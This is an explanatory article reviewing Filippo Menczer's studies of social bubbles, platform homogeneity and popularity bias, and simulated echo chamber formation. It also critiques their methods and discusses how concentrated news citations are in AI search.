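# Filippo Menczer's research on filter bubbles, echo chambers and online information exposure

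## What are online social bubbles, and how did the 2015 study measure them?

Filippo Menczer is a professor of informatics and computer science at Indiana University, where he directs the Observatory on Social Media. His group studies how information and misinformation spread through social networks, and how people manipulate those networks. Part of that work addresses the common worry that people with almost unlimited choice on the web end up reading a narrow range of things.

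In *Measuring online social bubbles* (2015), Dimitar Nikolov, Diego Oliveira, Alessandro Flammini and Menczer, colleagues at Indiana, used web traffic from one university to compare the sites that people reached from search engines, email and social media. Clicks from social media led to a narrower range of sites than clicks from search. They called this a social bubble. How closely it relates to two better-known ideas, the filter bubble and the echo chamber, depends on what each term means.

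### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and social bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview from the day the book came out, he defined a filter bubble as the "personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build separately for each user. He became interested in the subject after reading a Google blog post announcing that the company now personalised search for everyone. He and a friend then typed the same query into Google and got almost entirely different results. He objected that what people are likely to click on differs from what they need to know, and that the filtering is mostly invisible to them.

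The idea of the echo chamber comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and it begins with people's own choices. In a 2007 essay carried by the University of Chicago Law School, *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, he described a 2005 experiment in Colorado. The organisers put about 60 people into groups of five or six, with liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs in separate groups, and had them discuss civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. Almost every group became more extreme, and disagreement within the groups shrank. Sunstein feared that the internet lets people repeat this experiment on themselves every day. Ten years later he told Harvard Law School that he would not say people had become more isolated from diverse views overall, only that many like to isolate themselves.

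The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Echo chambers can also have other causes, including a person's own choice. Under the review's definition, people in an echo chamber must also be insulated from opposing views. Someone who follows only partisans on Twitter but watches the BBC still hears the other side, so data from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an echo chamber.

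Many researchers ignore these distinctions. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 studies, noted that researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and then used "echo chamber" for both. They also found that a study's method largely predicts its conclusion. Studies of who connects with whom, and computational studies of social media data, often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tend to challenge it. In September 2026 the media researcher Axel Bruns was still calling the hypothesis "nonsensical".

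The Indiana paper was first posted as a preprint in February 2015 under the title *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*. When *PeerJ Computer Science* published it that December, the title had changed to *Measuring Online Social Bubbles*. "Social" fits better because the researchers could not separate an algorithm's influence from a friend's, and they did not examine anyone's beliefs. They use "social bubble" to mean the narrower range of websites that people reach through social media, compared with search.

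The claim is therefore about sources, not viewpoints. Nikolov and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish opinion from reporting, or left from right, so that nobody's judgement of political slant could affect the result. Their measure works for any topic in any country, but it cannot measure agreement or disagreement, which was Sunstein's concern.

### Shannon entropy as a measure of diversity

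The study scores diversity with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. Take all the clicks that leave one kind of starting point, say search engines, and let p be the share of them that goes to a given website. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the websites reached. If every click goes to one site, H is zero. For a fixed number of sites, H is highest when each gets the same share.

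H can be interpreted as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the type of an item drawn at random (Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks*). In an example from Indiana University's press release, *Social media news consumers at higher risk of 'information bubbles,' study says* (2015), five clicks on CNN and five on MSNBC score higher than one on CNN and nine on MSNBC. H is exactly 1 in the even case, because one question settles which site it was, and about 0.47 in the lopsided case, because "MSNBC" is the right guess nine times out of ten.

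Raising 2 to the power of H converts the score into the number of equally visited websites that would give the same entropy. That number is 2 for the even reader and about 1.4 for the lopsided reader. The conversion makes it easier to picture the four samples that Nikolov and colleagues use to illustrate their data, each made up of 50 links from a single week.

| Sample of 50 links | Entropy | Equally visited sites |
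|---|---|---|
| Clicks by one search engine user | 5.1 | about 34 |
| Links shared by one Twitter user | 3.1 | about 9 |
| Search clicks by a group of people | 5.4 | about 42 |
| Social media clicks by a group of people | 4.2 | about 18 |

(The paper's formula leaves the base of the logarithm open, but the samples settle it. Fifty links can reach at most 5.6 with base 2 and only 3.9 with natural logarithms, so a score of 5.4 has to be base 2.)

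In the group search sample, nearly every click went to a different site, for a total of 42 sites. In the social media sample, the clicks went to 18 sites, and a few of those took much of the traffic. These samples were chosen to illustrate the difference. The study found that with fewer than 400 clicks, the entropies of the three kinds of traffic do not differ significantly, so the actual test needed far larger samples.

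Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues split diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly items fall among them) and disparity (how different the types are from one another). Entropy reflects variety and balance but, by design, also leaves out disparity. A person who divides ten clicks evenly among ten newspapers of the same party scores 3.3, while a person who divides them evenly between two newspapers that disagree about everything scores 1. The first person's sources are more diverse, but the second would probably rank higher on exposure to opposing views.

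### From raw clicks to a comparison

The main data came from equipment at the edge of Indiana University's network that recorded requests from inside the university for pages outside it. The data cover 41 months of traffic between October 2006 and May 2010, from more than 100,000 people. Each record holds the page requested, the page the request came from (the referrer) and the time. To protect privacy, the collectors kept nothing that could tie a request to a person or a computer.

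Much web traffic involves no human choice, because pages automatically load images, scripts and advertisements. The 2015 study therefore kept only requests from browsers and removed files that were not web pages, which shrank the data by a factor of five. It then reduced each address to its domain, so that every page on a newspaper's site counted as that newspaper.

Next they sorted the most popular referrers by hand into three groups. Search included Google, Yahoo and Bing; email included the webmail services of Yahoo, Microsoft and Google; social media included Facebook, Reddit, Twitter, MySpace, YouTube and LinkedIn. They dropped clicks that landed on a site in any of these groups, because they reasoned that refining a search or socialising on Facebook is not the discovery of new information. A click from Facebook to a YouTube video therefore does not count. To catch remaining automatic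 traffic, they checked the 100 most frequent destinations for each group, removed those that no person would have chosen to visit, and repeated this until all 100 looked legitimate. About 106 million clicks remained, to almost 7.18 million websites.

The researchers wanted their list of news outlets to include small ones, so they built it from DMOZ, an open directory of the web. They went through its news categories and their subcategories and removed blogging platforms, wikis and news aggregators, which left nearly 3,500 news sites.

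The three streams of traffic differed greatly in size. In the paper's table of top referrers, Google accounts for about 9.8 million clicks and Facebook for about 241,000, a ratio of about forty to one. Entropy depends on volume, since ten clicks can reach at most ten sites. As the number of clicks grows, rarely visited sites begin to appear and the score rises until it levels off. Comparing all search clicks with all social media clicks would therefore have made search look more diverse even if people behaved identically in both. To avoid this, the researchers took equal samples: 50,000 clicks per month from each stream for all sites, and 1,000 per month for news. A reviewer, whose comments appear in PeerJ's *Review History*, asked why they had not used a normalisation to correct for volume instead. They explain in the published paper that entropy grows with volume at a different rate for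 each kind of traffic, so each would need its own fitted curve.

Because the samples are equal in size, the result measures breadth per click. It doesn't account for the people in the data clicking through from search far more often than from social media, which would widen the range they reached through search even further. The news scores also can't be compared with the scores for all sites, because entropy can be at most 10 for 1,000 clicks and 15.6 for 50,000.

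### What the clicks showed

Social media traffic had significantly lower entropy than search traffic, both for all sites and for news sites alone. The paper plots the monthly entropies but doesn't list them, so it gives no exact figure for the gap. The direction of the gap looks solid, because it held whether sections such as sports.yahoo.com and finance.yahoo.com were counted as one site or two, and when entropy was replaced with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. The differences between the groups did not change significantly over three and a half years, which fits poorly with the university's press release announcing "the rise" of a collective social bubble.

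The finding that social media narrows what people reach compared with search deserves much more confidence than the same claim about email. The preprint's abstract claimed a narrowing only for social media, and the published abstract added email. But the results section mainly compares email with social media, not with search. Across all sites, email seemed to lead to a wider range than social media, but the difference was small and the data noisy. For news, social media was again narrower, and the difference was larger and more significant.

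### Does a narrow community mean narrow individuals?

The results so far describe users only as a group, because the Indiana records carry no identities. They show how the university's clicks were spread over websites, but nothing about any one student. The researchers called this finding a "collective social bubble".

A group can have a high score even when each of its members scores zero. If ten people each read only one newspaper, and each reads a different one, their combined clicks are spread evenly over ten sites. The group scores 3.3, but each person scores zero. If all ten people instead divide their time evenly among the same ten newspapers, the group still scores 3.3, and so does each person.

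The example follows from an exact rule, familiar from ecology, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) sets out. The diversity of a whole collection divided by the average diversity of its parts equals the diversity between the parts. In terms of entropy, and with an equal number of clicks per person, the collective score equals the average individual score plus a term for how much people's choices differ. A low collective score for social media could therefore mean that each person visits few sites, or that people visit much the same sites as everybody else, for example because one article spread across the whole campus.

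The second possibility is close to the opposite of an echo chamber. If the campus split into two camps that read entirely different sites, and each person visited as many sites as before, the collective entropy would go up. Personalised search has the same effect. When Pariser and his friend got different results for the same query, the filtering that alarmed him made their combined results more diverse. A collective score cannot show whether an audience is fragmented, and some kinds of fragmentation raise it.

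To test whether the diversity of pooled links reflected that of individual users' links, Nikolov and colleagues used two other datasets that did identify users. One was a log of AOL searches over three months in 2006, with more than 18 million clicks by over half a million people. The other was a sample of almost 1.3 billion public Twitter posts containing links, from more than 89 million users, between April 2013 and April 2014. For each day, they sampled 50 AOL users with 60 clicks each and 10,000 Twitter users with 10 links each. They computed the entropy of each user's links and averaged these scores, then computed the entropy of all the links pooled together. Across days, the average individual score and the pooled score had a correlation of 0.8 in each dataset.

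"Measuring online social bubbles" concludes that social bubbles probably exist for individuals too, and calls this evidence "indirect". The press release said that the extra datasets let the scientists "confirm" it, but "indirect" is more accurate because each correlation compares days within one medium. The AOL figure means that on days when searchers as a group ranged widely, the average searcher did too, and the Twitter figure means the same for people sharing links. Neither figure compares searchers with Twitter users. If every Twitter user's score rose by a full point, and the pooled score with it, the correlation would stay at 0.8 while the gap between the media shrank or vanished. The individual scores in the two datasets can't be compared directly either, since 60 clicks can reach an entropy of 5.9 and 10 links only 3.3.

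There are two further reasons for caution. The average individual score is one of the two parts that add up to the pooled score, so the two scores are almost bound to correlate to some extent. The daily quotas also select unusual people. The AOL log averages roughly 35 clicks per user over three months, so someone with 60 clicks in a single day was a very heavy searcher.

The argument needs the same measurement on identified people who use both search and social media. The 2015 paper acknowledged this, and *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov et al., 2018; in print 2019) later studied individual users and separate platforms.

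### The limits of the data

The click data come from one American university and end in May 2010, when MySpace was still among the top social referrers. The researchers called for the study to be repeated on other populations and noted in 2015 that both search and social media had already changed. Later research on news is mixed. The Reuters Institute review found that search engines, social media and other platforms generally lead to slightly more diverse news use. Both results can be true, because a click from Facebook may lead to a narrower set of outlets than a click from Google and still bring someone to a newspaper they would not otherwise have opened.

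Counting domains is also an imperfect way to measure diversity. A hundred Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects count as one site visited a hundred times, while the same wire story on ten newspaper sites counts as ten sources. The reviewer who had asked about normalisation also asked why ten articles from ten sites should be more diverse than ten from one. Nikolov and colleagues answered that they were assuming content varies more between sites than within them, and that measuring the variety inside a site was a research problem in its own right. Their assumption seems reasonable for news outlets but is much weaker for very large general sites.

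The Twitter data are also limited because they record what people shared, not what they read. The researchers assumed that users had visited the pages they posted. But people do share links without opening them, and they read a lot that they never post, so the sites someone shares may be a poor guide to the sites they see.

Finally, the study does not establish what narrows the range. It pools all social platforms, although Reddit and Facebook work quite differently, and it does not separate social effects from algorithmic ones. Whether a student in 2009 clicked on a link in Facebook depended on what her friends had posted, how the feed had ranked it and what she felt like opening. The data record only the click, and the authors doubted that anyone could separate these influences without controlled experiments on users.

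## Which platforms narrow what people read the most?

For the 2019 study, Nikolov et al., joined by Mounia Lalmas of Yahoo Research, had data on individual users and separate platforms, which the 2015 study lacked. Email led people to the narrowest range of websites, and search engines led them to the widest. Social media fell in between, with large differences between platforms.

The clicks came from Yahoo Toolbar, a browser add-on whose users had agreed to share their browsing data. Between July 2014 and March 2015 it recorded nearly 2.4 billion clicks by over 10.5 million users, to more than 33.7 million websites, from five kinds of platform:

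- email (Yahoo Mail, Gmail, AOL Mail)
- social media (Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Pinterest)
- search (Yahoo, Google, Bing, Ask)
- news recommendation (Google News)
- Wikipedia

The researchers expected every platform to show some bias, though in very different amounts. They thought social media would lead people to a narrower set of sites than other platforms do, because friends tend to resemble one another. They also thought search engines would favour popular sites more than other platforms do, because search rankings depend partly on popularity.

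### Scoring the two biases

Homogeneity bias is the tendency of a platform to send a user's clicks to few websites. The score turns Shannon entropy upside down and squeezes it into a range from 0 to 1:

B = 1 − H / log₂ |D|

H is the entropy of one user's clicks through one platform, and |D| is the number of websites those clicks could have reached. A platform's score is the average over its users.

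The paper's example has ten clicks landing on three sites. The study divides by the logarithm of the number of all target domains, which is 33.7 million, so a split of 8, 1 and 1 would score about 0.96 and a split of 4, 3 and 3 about 0.94. If those three sites were the whole web, the scores would be about 0.42 and 0.01. Even someone whose 100 clicks reached 100 different sites would score 0.73. A high score is therefore not alarming in itself, and only the differences between platforms mean much.

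Popularity bias is the tendency of a platform to send a user's clicks to already popular websites. To measure popularity without using the toolbar data, the researchers turned to PageRank, the measure on which Google built its early rankings. It imagines a surfer who wanders the web by following links at random and, 15% of the time, jumps to a random site instead. A site's PageRank is the share of visits it would get from this surfer:

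R(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 Σ R(j)/Nⱼ

N is the number of sites, the sum runs over every site j that links to site i, and Nⱼ is the number of sites that j links to. A site scores well if many sites link to it, especially sites that score well and link to few others. The study computed this score for more than 200 million domains.

Now line up the websites from lowest PageRank to highest, and let V(r) be the share of a user's clicks that goes to the bottom fraction r of the line. Plotting V against r gives a Lorenz curve. If clicks ignore popularity, the curve is a straight diagonal. If they favour popular sites, it sags below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient measures the sag:

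B = 1 − 2 ∫ V(r) dr

If a user sends 10% of her clicks to the less popular half of the web and 90% to the more popular half, spread evenly within each half, her score is 0.4. If she sent every click to the site with the highest PageRank, her score would be 1.

Someone who reads only one obscure blog has the highest possible homogeneity bias but hardly any popularity bias. A person can't have high popularity bias and hardly any homogeneity bias, because only a few sites are very popular, so someone who visits only those visits few sites.

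As a baseline, the researchers simulated a random walker that follows links in proportion to the traffic they carry, again with a 15% chance of jumping elsewhere. This baseline allows for some preference for popular sites, which is reasonable because sites may have become popular by being good. But the walker has no interests, so a person who checks the same weather page and football forum every day will look narrower than the walker on any platform. A score above the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the platform narrowed what people read.

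### Email scored highest and search lowest

Every platform scored above the baseline for both homogeneity bias and popularity bias, which supports the first hypothesis. Email scored highest on both, and search scored lowest.

The search engines were similar to one another, as were the email services, but the social platforms differed. YouTube had significantly more homogeneity bias than Pinterest, and Twitter had significantly more popularity bias than Tumblr. Facebook was moderate and supplied most of the social media traffic, so the score for "social media" is largely Facebook's. Nikolov et al. suggest that the differences reflect what each platform is for and who uses it, and they recommend studying social platforms separately.

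Homogeneity bias and popularity bias had a correlation of 0.83 across platforms. The platforms that narrowed people's reading most also tended to send them to the best-known sites, where different groups would presumably overlap. If platforms narrowed reading by steering each group to its own set of sites, one would expect high homogeneity bias without much popularity bias. The paper doesn't make this connection to the echo chamber debate.

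Few people used every platform heavily, so the main comparison draws a separate sample for each platform (500 users) and each category (1,200 users), with at least 100 clicks per user. The differences it found could therefore come from the users rather than the platforms. To check, the researchers took 250,000 users who had each made at least 1,000 clicks from search, from social media and from email. Those who most favoured search had the least homogeneity bias, followed by those who favoured social media and then email. This is much better evidence about individuals than the 2015 study had, but it still compares people with different habits rather than one person's search clicks with the same person's email clicks.

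### Why search engines did not favour popular sites

The low score for search contradicts the third hypothesis, but Menczer had seen a similar result before. In 2006 many researchers feared a vicious cycle in which search engines rank popular pages highly, people find those pages and link to them, and the links raise their ranking further. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) worked out how strong this cycle should be.

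Suppose the traffic to a page grows as kᵞ, where k is the number of links pointing to it. If people found pages only by following links, γ would be 1, and a page with ten times the links would get ten times the visitors. If they found pages only by searching, γ would be roughly 1.8, and ten times the links would bring about 63 times the visitors. The 1.8 is the product of two exponents, one for how steeply clicks fall down the list of results (about 1.63) and one for how a page's position in that list depends on its PageRank (about 1.1).

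Data on 28,164 pages fitted neither prediction. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, so less popular pages got more traffic than they would have even under random surfing. Fortunato and colleagues attributed this to people's search queries. A query usually matches only a tiny part of the web, and a page with few links can rank first within that part. When they included the variation in the number of results across actual queries, their model reproduced the observed relationship between links and traffic.

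Clicks can be concentrated on the top results within each search and still spread widely across searches. In *You are how (and where) you search?* (2023), an analysis of web tracking data, the top five results received around 90% of clicks.

The traffic figures in the 2006 paper counted all page views, however people arrived, so the link between the effect and search engines came from the model. The 2019 study makes this link directly by comparing clicks from search with clicks from elsewhere.

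It also found that overall traffic was now proportional to PageRank, with γ equal to 1 across four orders of magnitude. Nikolov et al. read this as a rise in popularity bias since 2006 and suggest social media, mobile browsing or a changing population of users as possible causes, though they didn't test any of them. The two papers measured both traffic and popularity differently, which may account for part of the change.

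### For news, the platform hardly mattered

Sunstein and Pariser worried about news and politics, not web browsing in general. When the researchers kept only clicks to a list of over 3,200 news sites, popularity bias rose significantly on all platforms, and the differences between platforms nearly vanished. The correlation between the two biases also disappeared.

Google News and Reddit were exceptions, with the lowest homogeneity bias. The researchers had not expected this, since Google News lets people filter out sources they dislike and coordinated voting can manipulate Reddit's rankings. They offer no explanation, but a plausible one is that both sites are designed to collect links from many publishers, whereas the news in a Facebook feed depends on what friends post.

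Moving from Facebook to Google would have broadened a person's browsing in general much more than their news reading. This disappointing result is probably the paper's most important for anyone worried about political information.

### Did social media turn out narrower, as predicted?

The paper describes the evidence for the second hypothesis as "mixed" in its results section, because Facebook's moderate score puts social media in the middle, but reports support for the same hypothesis in its conclusion.

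The comparison changed between the hypothesis and the conclusion. The hypothesis was that social media would show more homogeneity bias than *other platforms*, and the email results refute that. The conclusion compares social media only with search engines, on the grounds that these two are the main channels through which people find new information. That narrower claim holds up well and matches the 2015 study's findings, but since it was not the original hypothesis, "mixed" is the fairer verdict. The study also did not test the reason behind the prediction, that friends resemble one another, because the data contain no friendships.

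The email results are harder to explain. Nikolov and colleagues had tentatively found email more diverse than social media in the university data of 2006 to 2010, but it was the narrowest category of all in the toolbar data of 2014 and 2015. The 2019 paper mentions the earlier result but doesn't discuss the conflict, so the explanation that follows is inference.

Both results may be right, because the 2015 scores were collective and the 2019 scores are averages of individual ones. Everyone's inbox has its own small set of regular senders, such as a bank, an employer, and a few shops and newsletters. Each person would then click through to few sites, while the pooled clicks would look diverse. If so, email is an exception to the link between collective and individual diversity, which the 2015 study checked only for search and Twitter.

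The rules for counting clicks also changed. The earlier study excluded clicks that landed on search, email or social media sites, but the later one kept them in its main analysis. If someone clicks a Facebook email saying that a friend has tagged her in a photo, the 2019 study counts a visit to one of the most popular sites in the world. A few years of such notifications could raise email's scores on both measures. The gap between platforms almost disappears when only news sites are counted, which fits this explanation because the news list contains no social networks. This is weak support, though, because restricting the data to news changes much else too.

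The populations and years also differ, and people may have used email differently by 2015. Rescoring the toolbar data under the old counting rules, and then pooling the users, would show how much each factor contributes.

### Is the platform responsible, or the user?

Nikolov et al. define bias by what a platform exposes people to, but they measure it by what people visit, because they had no record of what appeared on anyone's screen. Exposure and visits can differ a great deal. People use search engines to find something new and email to deal with people they already know, so email could have the highest homogeneity bias even if no email service had ever filtered a message.

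Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, make the same objection to YouTube studies that rely on browsing records. These records show what users clicked but not what the site recommended, so researchers can't use them to measure how much of the bias comes from the recommender.

An audit can get closer to measuring the platform's own influence by fixing how people click and recording what they are offered. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, did this with real users, because bots have no viewing history for the algorithm to use. Megan Brown told The Markup that the team had recruited around 530 people through Facebook advertisements. The team found mild ideological echo chambers and attributed them mainly to users' own behaviour.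 But the algorithm also favoured videos similar to the one on screen, and the ideological range narrowed the longer people followed its suggestions. It also nudged users of all political views towards moderately conservative videos. The team did not find that it led users to increasingly extreme material.

Even with this design, it is hard to tell how much the algorithm or its users are responsible. In the first version of the work, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) concluded that the algorithm pushes real users into mild echo chambers. By 2026 the same team held user behaviour mainly responsible. Neither version settles whether the toolbar study was right about YouTube, because that study recorded which domains people visited but not which videos they watched. But the audit makes it hard to attribute the 2019 scores to the platforms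 alone.

In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026), Axel Bruns argues for dropping the ideas of echo chambers and filter bubbles altogether, saying that evidence for them is "sorely lacking". He cites a series of studies in which two people who enter the same search query at the same time nearly always get the same results, often in the same order. On social media, he argues, a bubble would have to block almost all outside information to detach anyone from reality, and most people don't choose their contacts by politics. Committed partisans don't avoid opposing views either. In 2009, visitors to the fascist site Stormfront were more likely to read the *New York Times* than visitors to Yahoo News were. Bruns thinks the real problem is that extremists are too well connected to everyone else.

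The traffic studies provide little evidence against this because they didn't measure isolation from opposing views. In one respect, they support him. If search results are nearly the same for everyone and the narrowest platforms send people to the most popular sites, then everyone reading the same few sources is a more likely danger than society splitting into isolated groups.

But Bruns's standard is very strict. Readers can lose a good deal of variety without joining anything like a cult, and the traffic studies do measure such losses. Davis (2024), in *Finding a Connection Between Digital Communication, Echo Chambers and Polarization*, also objects to the new consensus that research has debunked echo chambers, and argues for a more nuanced view of the evidence.

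### What happens when search gives an answer instead of links

In 2015, search engines returned a page of links, and the low bias of search depended on people clicking them. Many searches now produce a written answer with a few citations. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that in December 2025 Google placed an automatic summary, called an AI Overview, above the results for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries.

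News citations in AI search are heavily concentrated. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed about 366,000 citations from conversations between March and May 2025, and 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

| Provider | Gini coefficient of news citations | Share going to the top 20 outlets | Outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 707 |
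| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 1,430 |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 881 |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. Yang's Gini coefficient orders outlets by how often the systems cite them, not by PageRank, so it isn't comparable with the 2019 popularity scores. A higher coefficient also doesn't necessarily mean that the top outlets receive a larger share of citations. Perplexity's top 20 outlets receive the smallest share in the table, yet its Gini coefficient is higher than Google's because it also cites hundreds of outlets only once or twice. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found the same pattern in answers about politics, health and the environment, with a few sites cited often and many cited rarely.

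*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, by Carragher and Kathleen Carley (2026), offers the most direct comparison with human reading. Across 76 countries, news citations were more concentrated than visits to the same outlets for all five AI systems tested, from a median of 1.23 times for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of the countries, so the citations didn't simply follow what the public reads. Some of the gap may be unavoidable because an AI answer has room for only a few sources, and the prompts were mostly in English.

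Comparisons with ordinary search results suggest that AI search is less narrow than the search it replaces. The findings above don't show otherwise, because Yang has no list of links for comparison and Carragher's benchmark is all traffic to news sites, however people got there. In Grossman and colleagues' tests, the top source was one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google results, but for only 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that on average 53% of the domains behind an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results. The 2006 explanation would predict this, since people still ask specific questions, which still lead to obscure pages.

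However, the number of sources per answer can shrink. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real queries to several systems. GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources, while a page of Google results lists nine or ten. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact figures will have changed.

Readers also see less variety when an AI system cites many sites than when they visit many sites themselves. Kirsten and colleagues took questions with a yes, no or mixed answer and checked Google's top ten results for each. All ten agreed for only 16% of the questions, so a person scanning the page would usually have seen some disagreement. An AI system gives one answer, and most people stop there. According to 2025 Pew figures cited by Huang and colleagues, users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. The toolbar method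 would miss nearly all of this reading, because people who take the answer and leave never visit its sources.

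## How do influence and unfollowing produce echo chambers?

The traffic studies recorded clicks but not who followed whom or what anyone believed, so they couldn't show how an echo chamber forms. In *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019), Kazutoshi Sasahara, Wen Chen, Hao Peng, Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia, Alessandro Flammini and Menczer simulated a social network whose users drift towards opinions close to their own and sometimes unfollow accounts they disagree with. In the simulation, these two behaviours are enough to turn a random network into separate groups of like-minded users.

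### One step of the model

Each user holds an opinion between −1 and 1, which could stand for a position from left to right. At every step the program picks one user and shows her a screen of recent messages from the accounts she follows. Each message carries an opinion.

She takes notice only of messages within a set distance of her own opinion. Modellers call this rule bounded confidence, and it goes back to work on opinion dynamics from around 2000. A message inside the bound is concordant, and one outside it is discordant. Her opinion o then moves part of the way towards the average of the n concordant messages:

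new o = o + μ × (1/n) Σ (m − o)

The sum runs over the concordant messages, m is the opinion in each, and μ is the strength of influence. At μ = 0 her opinion never changes, and at μ = 1 it becomes the average of the opinions in those messages.

Suppose a user's opinion is 0, the bound is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, and her screen shows messages at 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8. The first three are within the bound, so they are concordant. They average about 0.13, and her opinion moves halfway to that average, to about 0.07. The message at 0.8 has no effect on her opinion.

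Next she either reposts a concordant message or writes a new one that states her own opinion. Finally, with some probability, she unfollows an account that passed on a discordant message (here, the source of 0.8) and follows another in its place. This is rewiring, and the researchers tried three rules for choosing the replacement:

- **Random:** she follows any account in the network.
- **Repost:** she follows the original author of a message that someone reposted to her.
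- **Recommendation:** she follows an account that has recently posted something concordant, wherever it sits in the network.

Opposing views neither persuade nor provoke anyone in this model, so unfollowing the account that posted 0.8 does not itself change her opinion. The replacement matters more because it may influence her. If the new account posts 0.3 and the other messages stay the same, her opinion moves to about 0.12 at her next update, compared with only 0.10 if she had kept the old account.

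### Influence and unfollowing, apart and together

With influence alone, opinions form clusters but the links never change, so users keep following accounts in other clusters, whose messages they see and ignore. With rewiring alone, users come to follow accounts they agree with, but no opinion changes, so opinions stay spread over their original range. A chain of links between users who agree can still connect one end of that range to the other. For example, someone at 0 can follow someone at 0.3, who follows someone at 0.6, and so on.

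Influence and unfollowing reinforce each other. As opinions cluster, the gaps between clusters grow wider than the bound, and any link across a gap can be unfollowed. The replacement links inside each cluster then bring its members' opinions closer together. Small amounts of influence and unfollowing are enough to produce echo chambers, and the process speeds up when both parameters exceed 0.1, so that users move more than a tenth of the way towards the average and rewire on more than one turn in ten.

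All three rewiring rules produce similar opinion clusters, but they differ in speed and in the networks they form. The recommendation rule is the fastest because every new link goes to an account that has just posted something the user agrees with. Random rewiring is slower because many of its new links go to accounts that will soon need replacing too.

The repost rule creates more closed triads and hubs than the other rules. If Ann follows Bob, and Bob reposts Carol, Ann may follow Carol too. She then gets Carol's messages both directly and through Bob, which can make one person's opinion look like two people's. Hubs grow because accounts with many followers get more reposts, which bring them more followers. The resulting network is likely to depend heavily on a few prominent accounts, though its members hold much the same opinions as under the other rules.

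### How well does the model match Twitter?

Sasahara and colleagues compared their simulation with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted political posts in the United States in 2010. They stopped the simulation once its network was as segregated as the real one, so the matching segregation is not evidence for the model.

Closed triads and opinion distances are more informative because the stopping rule did not determine them. The distances between users' opinions have two peaks, one for pairs in the same camp and one for pairs in opposite camps. The researchers judged the model consistent with the data.

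The test is still lenient. Any process that leaves two camps with settled opinions will produce two peaks, and closed triads are common wherever people link densely within a group. An explanation without influence, in which people joined Twitter with firm party loyalties and followed their own side, might well pass the same test.

The researchers needed an influence of only 0.015 to match the data, far below the level at which the process speeds up. With that value, the user in the example would have moved from 0 to 0.002 instead of 0.07. The fit therefore gives little reason to think that Twitter was changing people's politics quickly, though such small shifts can add up over many steps.

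Retweets also tend to show people at their most partisan. In *Political Polarization on Twitter* (2011), Michael Conover and colleagues concluded that retweeting produces homogeneous groups, while mentions and debates may keep the two sides in contact. A network built only from retweets therefore leaves out much of that contact.

Sasahara and colleagues also ran the model on a real follower network of 14,818 accounts. This was a useful check because real networks already have hubs and communities, unlike the random networks in the main simulations. It shows how the model's rules change a realistic network, but not whether real people behave as the model assumes. Testing that would require records of who unfollowed whom and what they had seen beforehand.

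### Are echo chambers inevitable?

The paper first appeared in May 2019 as "On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers". The title of the final version, from August 2020, says only that influence and unfollowing accelerate the emergence of echo chambers. The simulations support this claim much better than the claim of inevitability, although the abstract and discussion still use the word "inevitable".

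In the model, users can unfollow an account whose posts they disagree with at any time, but they have no reason to unfollow one that keeps posting things they agree with. Over time, disagreement disappears from users' feeds, and nothing in the model brings it back.

The model leaves out most of what could keep users who disagree in contact or bring them back together. No one new joins the network. Opinions never shift because of a war or a lost job, and users don't keep following a cousin or a football club whose politics they dislike. There is only one issue, so two people who disagree about it have nothing else in common. If echo chambers are inevitable in the model, that depends on these assumptions as well as on the confidence bound, which is the same for every user and never changes.

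Even if all of this were realistic, the argument would only show that people end up surrounded by agreement, which would also happen if everybody agreed. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) extended the model and varied the bound from 0.05 to 1. Near 0.4, the network usually split into two camps. They chose 0.45 for their main simulations so that some runs would end in consensus. A slightly more tolerant population can therefore sometimes avoid the split, even though people still influence and unfollow each other.

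The word "inevitable" also doesn't indicate how long the process takes. In the extended model, the time before activity died down ranged from about ten steps to about 100,000, depending on the parameters. If a real network were at the slow end, its users might move on to another platform or issue long before an echo chamber formed.

Echo chambers can also form without unfollowing. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) describes a simulation in which rapid sharing produces them while everyone's connections stay the same, provided that people consider the source of a message credible.

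### Segregation without influence or a wish for like-minded company

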